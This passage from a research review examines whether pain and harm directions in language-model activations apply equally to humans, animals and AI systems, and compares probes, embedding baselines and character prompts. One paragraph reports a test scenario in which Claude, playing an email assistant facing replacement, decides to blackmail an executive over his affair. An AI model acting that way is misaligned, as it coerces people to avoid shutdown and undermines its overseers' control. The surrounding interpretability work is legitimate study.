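They then scale the result to length 1. Denoising is meant to remove differences in topic or style that have nothing to do with pain. But the control sentences range from fear and disgust to arriving trains, so unpleasantness is probably one of the main ways they differ. Subtracting the controls and then denoising will therefore both tend to remove general negative valence. That helps to isolate pain, but it is a drawback for anyone looking for a patient-general signal, because it could also remove a representation of "something bad is happening to somebody".

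The resulting direction separates pain from the controls well. On held-out sentences, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 (median 0.98) for the version built from natural sentences (S2), and between 0.85 and 0.94 for the version built from a rigid template (S1). Small models did about as well as large ones. Base models also did about as well as instruction-tuned ones, so the models probably learn the direction in pretraining rather than in instruction tuning. Tagliabue and colleagues also found that S2 makes "hurt", "shame", "worthless" and "rejected" more likely as the next token, along with the Dutch, French and German words for pain. "Calm" and "relaxed" are at the opposite end of the direction, but so are "fear" and "concern".

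Sentences about injuries that nobody feels score between the painful sentences and the other controls, but their scores depend on which tokens' activations are used. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, these sentences moved closer to the ordinary controls. They suggest that at the last token the model has only just processed the negation and hasn't fully incorporated it. The models usually completed such sentences with "nothing" rather than "pain", yet "pain" remained about 50 times more probable than after an ordinary control sentence. The axis therefore responds mostly to pain that somebody feels, so it would be a poor detector of harm to a patient under anaesthetic.

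### The same pain in the third person

Painful sentences remain easy to separate from controls when the person in pain is "she" instead of "I", with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. But the mean score of painful S2 sentences falls from +0.84 in the first person to −0.07 in the third, and it falls in all 25 models.

The scores are standardised over the first-person sentences, half of which are painful, so the painless half must average −0.84. Sentences about someone else's pain therefore score about halfway between the painful and painless first-person sentences. The AUC can stay high despite this fall if the painless sentences also score lower in the third person.

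This already falls short of working "in the same way" for every patient, even though all the patients here are human and only the grammar changes. Part of the reason may be the prompt's ending. In "She burned her hand. I feel:", the model has to predict the feelings of the narrator, who isn't the one with the burn. In reply to a related worry, Tagliabue and colleagues say that all their directions share this ending, so it can't explain why the pain direction behaves differently from the fear direction. It could still explain some of the fall between "I" and "she", and repeating the measurement with "She feels:" would show how much.

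### Insulted models and grieving users

The sentences contain no AI system, so the researchers wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. In eleven categories the user harms the model, for example by gaslighting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, dismissing its personhood, insulting it, threatening to shut it down or giving it tedious tasks. In five the user suffers from physical pain, a psychological crisis, grief, abuse or the shock of witnessing harm. The remaining five are neutral, such as casual chat and factual questions. The researchers took the activation at the last token before the model replies and standardised the scores within each model over all 420 conversations. The pain axis here is the average of S1 and S2.

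| Direction | Harm to the model | Suffering of the user | Neutral conversations | Self-other gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain axis | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 | +1.03 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 | −0.21 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 | −0.06 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 | −0.29 |

In all 25 models, conversations in which the model is harmed score higher on the pain axis than conversations in which the user is suffering. In 23 of the models, they also score higher than neutral conversations. The neutral conversations are a better baseline than zero, because zero is the average of a pool in which the model is mistreated in more than half of the conversations. Relative to the neutral conversations, harm to the model raises the score by 0.78 and the user's suffering lowers it by 0.25.

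Nearly all of that drop comes from one category, users in physical pain (a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone), which scores −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories. The other four kinds of suffering, which include grief and crisis, average about −0.39, almost the same as the neutral conversations, so the axis hardly responds to them. Tagliabue and colleagues take this as a sign that physical pain is marginal to how models represent pain. Another possible reason is that the word "concern" is at the negative end of S2. A model about to answer someone with a broken arm is likely to express concern, and preparing to do so could lower the score.

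These results are evidence against a patient-general pain axis. A kidney stone is one of the clearest cases of pain in the set, so activation along a direction that represented pain in any patient should rise for it. Hypotheses that allow for weaker signals in some patients don't explain the results either, because they predict a smaller rise, not a fall. It remains unclear whether the difference comes from the kind of patient or from its role in the conversation.

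The results on the other directions are quite different. On negative emotion, harm to the model scores 1.02 above the neutral conversations and the user's suffering scores 1.08 above. On fear, the figures are 0.90 and 1.12. A direction that generalised across patients would give similar results when tested on two of them. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the situation as distressing for the user, but along directions other than the pain axis.

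It is less clear that these directions respond specifically to suffering. The direction built from bad states of the world, such as things falling into disrepair, scored higher for suffering users (+0.60) than the directions for fear or negative emotion. A general signal for bad news would produce the same pattern, and the 420 conversations include no case like the dented car that could distinguish such a signal from a response to suffering.

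The comparison is also not quite equal, because the pain directions have a different baseline from the other three. As the previous section described, that baseline removes much of the general unpleasantness that pain shares with negative emotion, while the other three directions keep it. A pain direction built against neutral sentences might well rise for a grieving user, so it would be useful to see the same table with all four directions built that way.

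A more basic objection is that the conversations differ in content as well as in target. The model is subjected to gaslighting, insults, coercion and threats, while the user suffers bereavement, illness and abuse. If type of harm were crossed with target in a factorial design, two of the four cells would be nearly empty, because the model is never bereaved and the user is never insulted in the conversation itself. Tagliabue and colleagues concede that "part of the gap may reflect content rather than whose harm it is". The words that the axis promotes strengthen the objection, since "worthless", "rejected" and "shame" suit a person who is being belittled much better than one with a kidney stone. So does the ranking of the harms, with gaslighting (+0.85) and repeated rejection (+0.72) at the top and tedious tasks at only +0.05. Threats of shutdown score +0.23, against +0.70 on fear, which fits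 a harm that hasn't happened yet.

Even if the pain axis represents being belittled, the dependence of its score on the target of the insults would still need explaining. When users direct the same insults at themselves instead of the model, the score rises only about half as far above the neutral level. The rise therefore seems to depend partly on the target and partly on the content. The cleanest way to measure each effect would be to have one speaker in a three-way conversation insult either the model or another participant in identical words.

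### Felt and observed pain in the brain

Brain imaging researchers have used this kind of test for longer. They find a pattern of activity that tracks pain volunteers feel, then check whether it also tracks pain they see in others. Krishnan, Woo, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, used painful heat for felt pain and pictures of injured hands and feet for observed pain. The pattern for felt pain predicted its intensity in new people, but each pattern was at chance on the other kind of pain. Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier had reported the opposite for smaller regions in *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity in Insular and Cingulate Cortex* (2011). Evidently, two overall patterns can differ even when part of the tissue responds similarly to both, just as two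 harm directions can fail to transfer and still share a component. The comparison with language models applies only to the logic of the test, because the volunteers felt the heat, while a model receives both an insult to itself and a user's kidney stone as text.

### Whose emotion the vectors track in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's April 2026 study of emotion concepts examines activations at many more positions in the text than the one before the reply. For each of 171 emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They then denoised the vectors much as the pain axis was denoised, but with components taken from neutral transcripts.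 The vectors therefore come from stories about third-person characters, and the experiments test whether they also track the emotions of the user and the assistant.

One experiment used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply. In one, a user has put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation, and in another, a user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The researchers measured all the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.11. The vector for "loving" rose at the colon for every prompt. Scores at the colon predicted those over the first 20 tokens of the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.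 Eight prompts is a small sample, but the same vectors seem to follow the user's emotion during the user's message and switch to the assistant's at the colon.

An emotion vector sometimes activates when nobody in the text feels that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested a prompt in which a user feels great because a dose of Tylenol has taken away all pain, and asks for help getting more. They changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose, both on the user's words and, most clearly, at the colon. They interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. Activation along a harm direction could rise in the same way for a pig calmly eating poisoned feed, in which case the score would reflect danger rather than suffering.

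They also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", activation of the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently linked each emotion to the person who had it and retrieved it when that person was mentioned again. The same vector represented an emotion whichever person had it, as a patient-general direction should. Replacing one of the two people with a pig or a chatbot would be a small change and would test patient categories directly.

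The study comes closest to such a comparison in a test scenario where the model plays Alex, an email assistant about to be replaced. Sofroniew and colleagues report in their summary for Anthropic that the "desperate" vector is active while the model reads emails in which the company's technology chief begs a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. The vector is active again when the model, as Alex, considers its own position and decides to blackmail him. The same vector thus responds to a fictional human and to an AI character in one transcript. However, this is a single case study on an early snapshot of the model, and it doesn't measure whether the vector works equally well for both. Desperation is also different from harm, although the two often go together.

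None of these vectors stays active for as long as somebody has the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would, training it on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with under 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues. The same could happen to a harm probe with excellent AUCs on texts that its makers generated, so it should also be tested on ordinary text.

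These findings suggest that the pain axis may represent the pain of whoever is currently speaking. In the Claude dialogues described earlier, the model had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party's. The vectors from the stories resemble the speaker's set. If the pain axis also represents the speaker's pain, it should be high for "I" and lower for "she". When the model is about to answer, it should be high if somebody has insulted the model and low if the user has a kidney stone. Tagliabue and colleagues found both patterns.

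To test the idea more directly, they also rewrote 159 of the 220 harm conversations so that the words could apply to anyone, then swapped the roles. The assistant now says every line, the insults target the human, and the activation is taken from the point where the user is about to reply. Harm still scored +0.46, the other speaker's suffering −0.52 and the neutral conversations −0.48, with harm above suffering in all 25 models. A direction that represented only harm to AI systems should not have produced this result. Giving the listener other identities also made little difference. Tagliabue and colleagues consider the results consistent with an axis that tracks the reply position, but not proof of it, because a representation of the model's own pain could appear at the same token.

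No experiment has yet measured activation along the pain axis on the user's own words. If the axis follows the current speaker, activation should be high while the user describes the broken arm and drop once the assistant's turn begins. If it stays low throughout, the explanation must be the content or the patient.

The case for patient-general fear is also weaker because the activations were read just before the reply. In Claude, the vectors at that point mostly predict the emotion of the coming reply, and a reply to someone in crisis is likely to sound worried. The rise in fear for suffering users could therefore come from the assistant's worry about them rather than from a representation of their distress. The same doubt applies to the near-equal scores on negative emotion.

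### Emotion directions that hold across datasets

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tested whether directions for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise carry over from one body of text to another. They used tweets, everyday dialogues, crowdsourced descriptions of events (in two versions) and scenarios written by a language model to evoke a particular emotion. For each emotion, they paired texts that express it with texts that express a different one, and extracted a direction from up to 200 such pairs. A direction classifies a new pair correctly if the text with the emotion scores higher, so chance is 50%.

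They then applied the directions from the generated scenarios to the other datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, these transferred directions averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 88% for directions extracted from each dataset itself. In Gemma 2 9B, both averages were 90%. (The averages are calculated from the accuracies that Maheswaran and Desarkar list for each emotion and dataset.) Transferred directions were sometimes better than a dataset's own. On tweets, for example, the transferred fear direction in Llama was 77.5% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the one extracted from the tweets, perhaps because the generated scenarios express emotions more clearly. The design also guards against one of the problems with the pain axis, since a direction that separates sadness from anger and fear can't rely on negative valence alone.

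The accuracies are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the model's best-performing layer. The similarity between directions also depends on the layer. In Gemma's early layers, the directions from different datasets had little in common, and some were opposed. They became similar only from the middle layers on, which is another reason to compare harm directions at every layer.

Choi and Weber (2026) provide some background on valence in general in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions, and trained a classifier to separate each pair of emotions by the model's activations. They then drew a map using each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, so that emotions that are hard to tell apart lie close together. The positive and negative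 emotions form the two arms of a V, with the neutral comments near the point. The map matched human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Valence is thus a prominent part of how these models arrange emotions, but not the only part, since the distances between emotions are spread over many dimensions.

Neither study sorts its texts by the kind of being that has the emotion. People wrote the tweets and Reddit comments, mostly about their own lives. A direction for fear that works on both invented scenarios and real tweets generalizes across sources and styles of text, but it may or may not work on text about a frightened pig in a slaughterhouse.

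## Whether probes read harm or only the words for it

A harm direction that works on sentences about both a scalded nurse and a scalded pig may have captured only the word "scalded". Writers use much the same words for injured humans and injured animals ("pain", "wound", "cruel"), which can make separate directions look like one. Texts about AI systems use other words, such as "delete", "shut down" and "retrain", which mostly appear in sentences about files and servers, where nobody is harmed. A direction built from these texts could look unrelated to the human one even if the model represents both harms in the same way.

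Suppose that each harm direction is the sum of a part for the harm itself and a part for the vocabulary, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Nurses and pigs share the vocabulary part but have unrelated harm parts. Nurses and chatbots share the harm part but have unrelated vocabulary parts. Then

cos(d(nurse), d(pig)) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5

cos(d(nurse), d(chatbot)) = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

The two cosines are equal, although this model represents harm to nurses and chatbots identically and harm to nurses and pigs separately.

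The size and even the sign of the bias also depend on where the texts come from, so researchers have to measure it on their own texts. A vet's notes on the pig share many words with the nurse's medical record, but a slaughterhouse manual uses terms such as "culling", "stunning" and "processing", so its vocabulary is further from the hospital's.

### The pain axis rebuilt from word vectors

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging these vectors over a sentence ignores word order, so "the nurse bit the pig" and "the pig bit the nurse" have the same average. Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt the pain axis from four such embeddings (two sizes of GloVe, word2vec and fastText), using the same sentences and method. On held-out S2 sentences, the new directions separated pain from the controls with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88.

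The lowest AUC among the language models was 0.91, only slightly better than that of the embeddings, so an AUC of about 0.9 is weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond which words go together. The embeddings do much worse on the other pain-axis results. Every row in the table except the cosines and the self-other gap is a difference calculated from the scores that Tagliabue and colleagues list.

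| | Language models (mean of 25) | GloVe 100 | GloVe 300 | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of S1 with S2 | +0.61 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.30 |
| Harm to the model, relative to neutral | +0.78 | +0.32 | +0.45 | +0.54 | +0.62 |
| Suffering of the user, relative to neutral | −0.25 | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.38 | +1.06 |
| Self-other gap | +1.03 | +0.06 | +0.30 | +0.16 | −0.44 |
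| Change in painful sentences from "I" to "she" | −0.91 | +0.45 | +0.30 | −0.06 | −0.39 |

In all four embeddings, harm to the model scores well above the neutral conversations, and the rise is 41% to 79% as large as in the language models. Vocabulary could therefore explain a good part of the language models' rise. It can't explain their scores for suffering users, which are below neutral, whereas every embedding scores these users above neutral. A word detector would be expected to score them above neutral too, since users in distress also write about grief, shock and abuse.

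The low score for users in physical pain now looks like weaker evidence against a patient-general axis. It is the lowest of the 21 categories in the language models and in both versions of GloVe, the second lowest in word2vec, and 16th of 21 in fastText. Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether unusual vocabulary explained the low score. Excluding very common words, 55% of the words in these conversations occur in no other category, the third-highest share. Accusations of moral failure have the highest share, 62%, but score in the middle of the range, so having many such words doesn't by itself lower the score.

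In the last row of the table, painful sentences score lower in the third person in all 25 language models but higher in GloVe. This shows that the language models distinguish who is in pain, but not that migraines and kidney stones score low for that reason. The other four kinds of user suffering are better evidence, because they average about the same as the neutral conversations in the language models but roughly 0.4 to 1.2 higher in the embeddings.

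How scores change across conditions is more informative than whether a probe separates harmful from harmless text, especially where the scores change in opposite directions for the word vectors and the language models. But averaged word vectors are a weak baseline, because any system that processes word order should differ from them in some way.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses stronger baselines. Its probes predict which capabilities a query requires from a model's activations. It compares them with three text-only baselines: word counts, short word sequences and E5, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. On ordinary queries, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got the full set of labels right 94% of the time, against 83% to 86% for the baselines. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the baselines to between 36% and 39%, so the probe's lead over the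 best baseline grew from 8 points to 22. A harm probe that captures more than vocabulary should also gain a larger lead when wording is an unreliable guide to harm.

### The same words aimed at someone else

In the pain axis study's conversations, users who mistreat the model say "you", while users who suffer say "I". To test whether "you" is enough to raise the score, Tagliabue and colleagues generated 60 kind messages that offer the model praise, compassion or validation, in the style and length of the gaslighting ones. These averaged −0.03 on the pain axis, compared with +0.43 for harm to the model, and scored below harm in 24 of the 25 models. But they scored 0.32 above the neutral conversations, compared with only 0.09 above neutral on the fear direction. Addressing the model therefore seems to raise the pain score somewhat, even when the message is friendly.

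For the second control, Tagliabue and colleagues took 60 conversations in which the user insults the model, denies its personhood or harshly criticises its work, and rewrote them so that the user says the same things about themselves. For example, "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot".

| | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user | Drop | Models with a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 | 0.46 | 22 of 25 |
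| Denial of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 | 0.51 | 22 of 25 |
| Rude critique | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.39 | 24 of 25 |

Fear fell by about 0.2 in each category and negative emotion by 0.10 to 0.14, while the average over ten random directions hardly changed. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the rewrite changed more than the target, for instance by dropping a demand for a better answer. Excluding those pairs reduces the average drop on the pain axis from 0.45 to 0.39.

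Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that wording alone can't explain the pain axis. That is right if "wording" means the insults without the pronouns. But the two controls together come close to a factorial design, and comparing the scores gives the conclusion less support. Insults aimed at the model average +0.51, the same insults aimed at the user +0.05, kind messages to the model −0.03, and neutral conversations about −0.36. Relative to neutral, addressing the model adds about 0.32 and insulting content about 0.41. If these effects simply added up, insults aimed at the model would score about +0.37. The observed score is only 0.14 higher, so most of the rise from neutral doesn't require the model to combine the insult with its target.

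This calculation is rough. The kind messages imitate gaslighting rather than insults, and the neutral conversations stand in for the missing fourth condition, in which users praise themselves. Users who berate themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the pain score by itself, as Tagliabue and colleagues note. In that case, insulting content adds more than 0.41, and the combination explains even less. However, averaged word vectors also include "you" and "I", and they don't reproduce the self-other gap. The missing condition would be easy to run and would show how much of the effect depends on who is insulted.

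### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Researchers who build probes for dangerous requests have dealt for longer with probes that detect vocabulary rather than harm. The harmfulness of a request differs from harm to a patient, but probes for both can fail in the same ways.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions, with over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences mostly exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy recovered to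 between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets as well as their alarming words. In a study of patients, a sentence frame that occurs only in the texts describing harm could mislead a probe as badly as the word "scalded".

A harder test uses alarming words in both classes. XSTest, a public collection of prompts, contains 250 safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording, such as the same question about a person. Wang and colleagues found that their probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports better results for probes trained on XSTest itself, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in four base models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. It held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart,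 because the two share alarming words.

These probes were then tested on OR-Bench, a second collection by other authors. They flagged 29% to 42% of its harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Their lead over the text-only classifier had been 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, but on OR-Bench it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. So a probe that can tell harm from harmful-sounding words on the kind of text it was trained on can do so less reliably on other text.

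A model may still represent the difference even when a probe fails in this way. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built a harmfulness direction for each of five models from broad datasets and tested it on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and with a similar framing. AUC fell from at least 0.996 on broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Text-only classifiers also lost accuracy. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models Schwarz tried, so the activations contained it, but the broad training data didn't require a probe to use it.

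If the unhurt nurses in a probe's training set are all having a pleasant day, the probe can separate them from the hurt nurses by detecting hospital emergencies instead of harm. It will then fail on pigs, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents harm to nurses and harm to pigs separately, when the only problem is the choice of controls.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* shows that this problem can be worse in languages that are rarer in a model's training data. A probe trained on English requests was tested in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts (easy negatives) and then with XSTest's harmless prompts that sound alarming (hard negatives). In Qwen2.5 7B, switching to the hard negatives lowered the AUC by an average of 0.017 in French, Spanish and Mandarin, 0.042 in Hindi, Vietnamese and Arabic, and 0.276 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic.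 In Amharic it fell from 0.977 to 0.561, close to chance. The three language groups ranked in the same order in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B.

Poor translation probably doesn't fully explain the drop in AUC. Translations back into English suggest that the Telugu and Vietnamese prompts were translated about equally well, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens per word in each language accounts for about half of the pattern, though nine languages are too few to isolate the cause.

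The high scores may be inflated. The French score of 0.993 is weak evidence of how the probe would do on new requests, because it was trained on all the English prompts and tested on translations of them. The English score of 0.997 on XSTest comes from five-fold cross-validation, apparently without keeping related prompts in the same fold. That may be one reason it is so far above the 0.88 to 0.93 in the study that held out whole prompt types, although the models and token positions also differ.

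Harm to an octopus or a chatbot is probably much rarer in training text than harm to a person. By analogy, a probe trained on harm to humans might seem to work on those patients with easy controls but fail with hard ones. No study has tested this.

### Welfare vocabulary in texts about animals

In one documented case involving animals, vocabulary produced an apparent effect. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) studied which features of writing about animal welfare influence a model trained on it. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features, and kept the topic the same and the length similar within each pair. In one pair on moral vocabulary, the first passage uses the words "cruelty" and "moral duty", the latter about freeing trapped animals, while the second uses "protocol" and "contamination risk".

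Brazilek and Dunn's first method, which estimates how much each training passage influences a model, gave unstable results. They then fine-tuned a model on each version and measured its perplexity, which is how poorly it predicts a text, on questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none. But the versions also differed in how many welfare words they contained. When Brazilek and Dunn wrote new pairs in which the two versions shared at least 94% of their distinct welfare words, both effects almost disappeared, which indicates that the model had learned to expect those words.

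They then switched to a test of 50 questions, each pairing an answer that favours the animals with one that acknowledges their suffering but decides against them. The two answers share most of their welfare vocabulary. On this test, nine of the ten features had a significant effect in Llama 3.2 1B and six did in Mistral 7B. Balancing the vocabulary therefore removed an artefact of the perplexity test, but the training passages still changed which answer the models preferred. The passages themselves were not balanced this way, so their moral words may still cause the shift in preference.

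This evidence is about fine-tuning, not activations, but anyone building a harm direction for animals would write very similar pairs. One pair on severity of harm contrasts a trapped animal that is bleeding and breathing with difficulty with one that rests calmly. A direction built from such pairs could detect blood and laboured breathing rather than harm, and would then transfer very well to injured nurses.

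### Controls for a comparison of patients

The following five controls address different parts of the problem. The example sentences are new and untested.

- An embedding baseline fills the same transfer matrix with directions built from averaged word vectors. It measures how much transfer word similarity alone can produce. If a nurse direction separates hurt from unhurt pigs with an AUC of 0.87 in the language model and 0.85 in GloVe, the result says almost nothing about the model. If GloVe fails to transfer from nurses to chatbots and the language model succeeds, the result is much stronger. A sentence embedding should go alongside it, since averaged word vectors ignore word order.

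- With held-out verbs, the probe trains on patients who are scalded, cut or starved and is tested on patients who are crushed or drowned. This removes memory of particular harm words, and it has to apply across categories, so a verb used for the nurses in training can't reappear with the pigs in the test. Close synonyms are still a problem because "scorched" is a near neighbour of "scalded" in any embedding. Running the embedding baseline on the same split shows how much help they give.

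- Invented species names remove what the model associates with a familiar name, such as bacon with "pig". They also allow something that real names don't. One text can introduce velks as burrowing mammals and another as maintenance robots, and both can continue with "The branch hit the velk." The name and the verb are then identical across categories, which guards against a false separation as well as a false match. The model may take an unknown species for a fictional one, so the introduction should read like a field guide or a product manual.

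- Harmless texts that sound harmful remove alarming words as a cue. The nurse nearly died laughing, the pig demolished its breakfast, and a grandmaster crushed the chatbot at chess. Some controls should share the topic as well as the words, such as a lecture on treating scalds in pigs. Every patient category needs equally difficult controls, because a category with easy ones will look better represented than it is.

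- Harm described without harm words removes the explicit vocabulary altogether. The nurse holds her forearm under the cold tap and can't finish her shift, the pig won't put weight on its left hind leg, and by Monday no copy of the chatbot is left on any server. Keeman's vignettes did this for emotions. The probe can now succeed only if the model infers the harm, and a low score for the chatbot might mean that the model doesn't regard the loss of every copy as harm. Asking the model directly whether anyone in the passage came to harm would help to tell that apart from a failure of the probe.

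## Assigned characters, fictional frames and human-like wording

People often write about animals, machines and even teapots as if they were human, which is called anthropomorphism. For example, a picture book might describe Rosie the pig sobbing all night because the farmer broke his promise, while the farm's records describe sow 41 as off her feed and vocalising. A harm direction that responds to both the scalded nurse and Rosie may be responding to the sobbing and the broken promise, and may not respond to sow 41 at all. Matching the harm words doesn't solve this, because a name, a motive or the ability to speak can make a pig human-like without any word for harm. Conversely, if the nurses' texts are full of feelings and the pigs' texts are clinical, the harm directions for nurses and pigs may look separate only because of the style.

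With AI systems, the human-likeness can come from training as well as from the prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They note that Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. If a model represents its own character partly as a person, a harm direction might cover that character for the same reason it covers the nurse.

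### Nine identities for the one about to reply

Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether the pain axis depends on who is listening. They removed the chat template and called the two parties Speaker 1 and Speaker 2. Each conversation opened with Speaker 1 asking "Who are you?" and Speaker 2 giving one of nine identities. The rest came from the set they had rewritten to suit any listener. They read the activation at the point where Speaker 2 was about to reply.

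| Identity of Speaker 2 | Harm to Speaker 2 | Suffering of Speaker 1 | Neutral conversations | Gap ratio | Replies in character (instruction-tuned models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | +0.55 | −0.51 | −0.70 | baseline | n/a |
| The model's own name | +0.57 | −0.72 | −0.54 | 1.00 | 51% |
| Claude | +0.58 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1.06 | 51% |
| ARIA, an AI | +0.59 | −0.73 | −0.57 | 1.12 | 47% |
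| Maria, a nurse | +0.57 | −0.59 | −0.67 | 1.00 | 28% |
| Marie Curie | +0.58 | −0.67 | −0.61 | 1.07 | 54% |
| Rex, a talking dog | +0.60 | −0.66 | −0.65 | 1.11 | 39% |
| A talking teapot | +0.59 | −0.68 | −0.63 | 1.08 | 38% |
| Jack, a masochist | +0.58 | −0.59 | −0.69 | 1.07 | 22% |
| Jack, a sadist | +0.58 | −0.61 | −0.66 | 1.05 | 26% |

The score for harm is between +0.57 and +0.60 under every identity. It is higher than the score for the other speaker's suffering in all 25 models for eight of the characters, and in 24 of the 25 for Maria.

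Tagliabue and colleagues standardised the scores separately for each model and identity, which can make the harm column look more uniform than the original scores. If the teapot identity halved every score, the column would stay the same, but the gap ratio would fall. This ratio is the gap between harm and suffering before standardising, divided by the same gap with no identity, so 1 means no change. The median ratios run from 1.00 to 1.12, so the response is about as strong for a teapot as for Marie Curie. Neither measure would show whether a character shifted all the scores by the same amount.

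The other columns do change with the character. Speaker 1's suffering scores 0.19 above the neutral conversations when Speaker 2 has no stated identity, 0.16 to 0.22 below them when Speaker 2 is an AI, and within 0.10 of them for the remaining characters. The increase when Speaker 2 has no stated identity weakens an argument against a patient-general axis. That argument was that the user's suffering lowered the score below neutral in ordinary chats, which a shared direction can't easily explain. A small common response to anyone's suffering therefore remains possible, although harm to Speaker 2 raises the score by 1.25 in the same condition. These differences have no confidence intervals, so the smaller ones may be noise.

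The identities also affect the comparison directions. In ordinary chats, fear, negative emotion and sadness all scored a little higher for the suffering user than for the mistreated model. Under all nine identities, they scored higher for the mistreated listener, by 0.05 to 0.31. This happened even when Speaker 2 gave the model's own name, so the two-line introduction itself probably caused the reversal. The pain axis still had by far the largest gap, at 1.16 to 1.33.

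### Why Rex is not an animal patient

Rex, the dog character, has the highest score in the harm column (+0.60), but this is not a result about real animals. Rex understands English, and his troubles are gaslighting, insults and rejected work. None of the 420 conversations is about the kinds of harm a real dog might suffer, such as heat, thirst or boredom. After the opening exchange, Rex and Marie Curie are given exactly the same words, so only one line of introduction identifies Rex as a dog.

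The teapot scored +0.59, almost the same as Rex's +0.60, so Rex's score doesn't show that the axis covers animals. Insults probably raise the score whichever character hears them. A test of animal suffering would need a dog that doesn't speak, an injury that dogs actually get, and a narrator, so that the dog isn't about to reply.

When a model plays a talking dog, it may represent the character partly as a small human. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, as it answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or wrote a story. They looked for SAE features that differed between these settings and named each one by adding it to the activations and seeing how the output changed. For Poppy, they found a "dog" feature at layer 9. By layer 17, her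 characteristic features included "young child" and "childlike", and at layer 22 "heavy sensory". This is only one dog in one small model, but it gives some reason to expect that harm to Rex and harm to a child would look alike inside a model for reasons that have little to do with dogs.

### Whether the models stayed in character

The character test also assumes that the models took on the identities, and there is reason to doubt that they did. Tagliabue and colleagues collected 4,500 replies, covering 20 harm conversations for each model and character, and had a language model label them. When instruction-tuned models played Rex, 39% of their replies were in character, 11% were out of character, 34% would have suited either Rex or the model itself, and 16% were garbled. Base models did worse. As Maria, they stayed in character in 6% of replies and produced garbled text in 63%, often by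 repeating "I am Maria".

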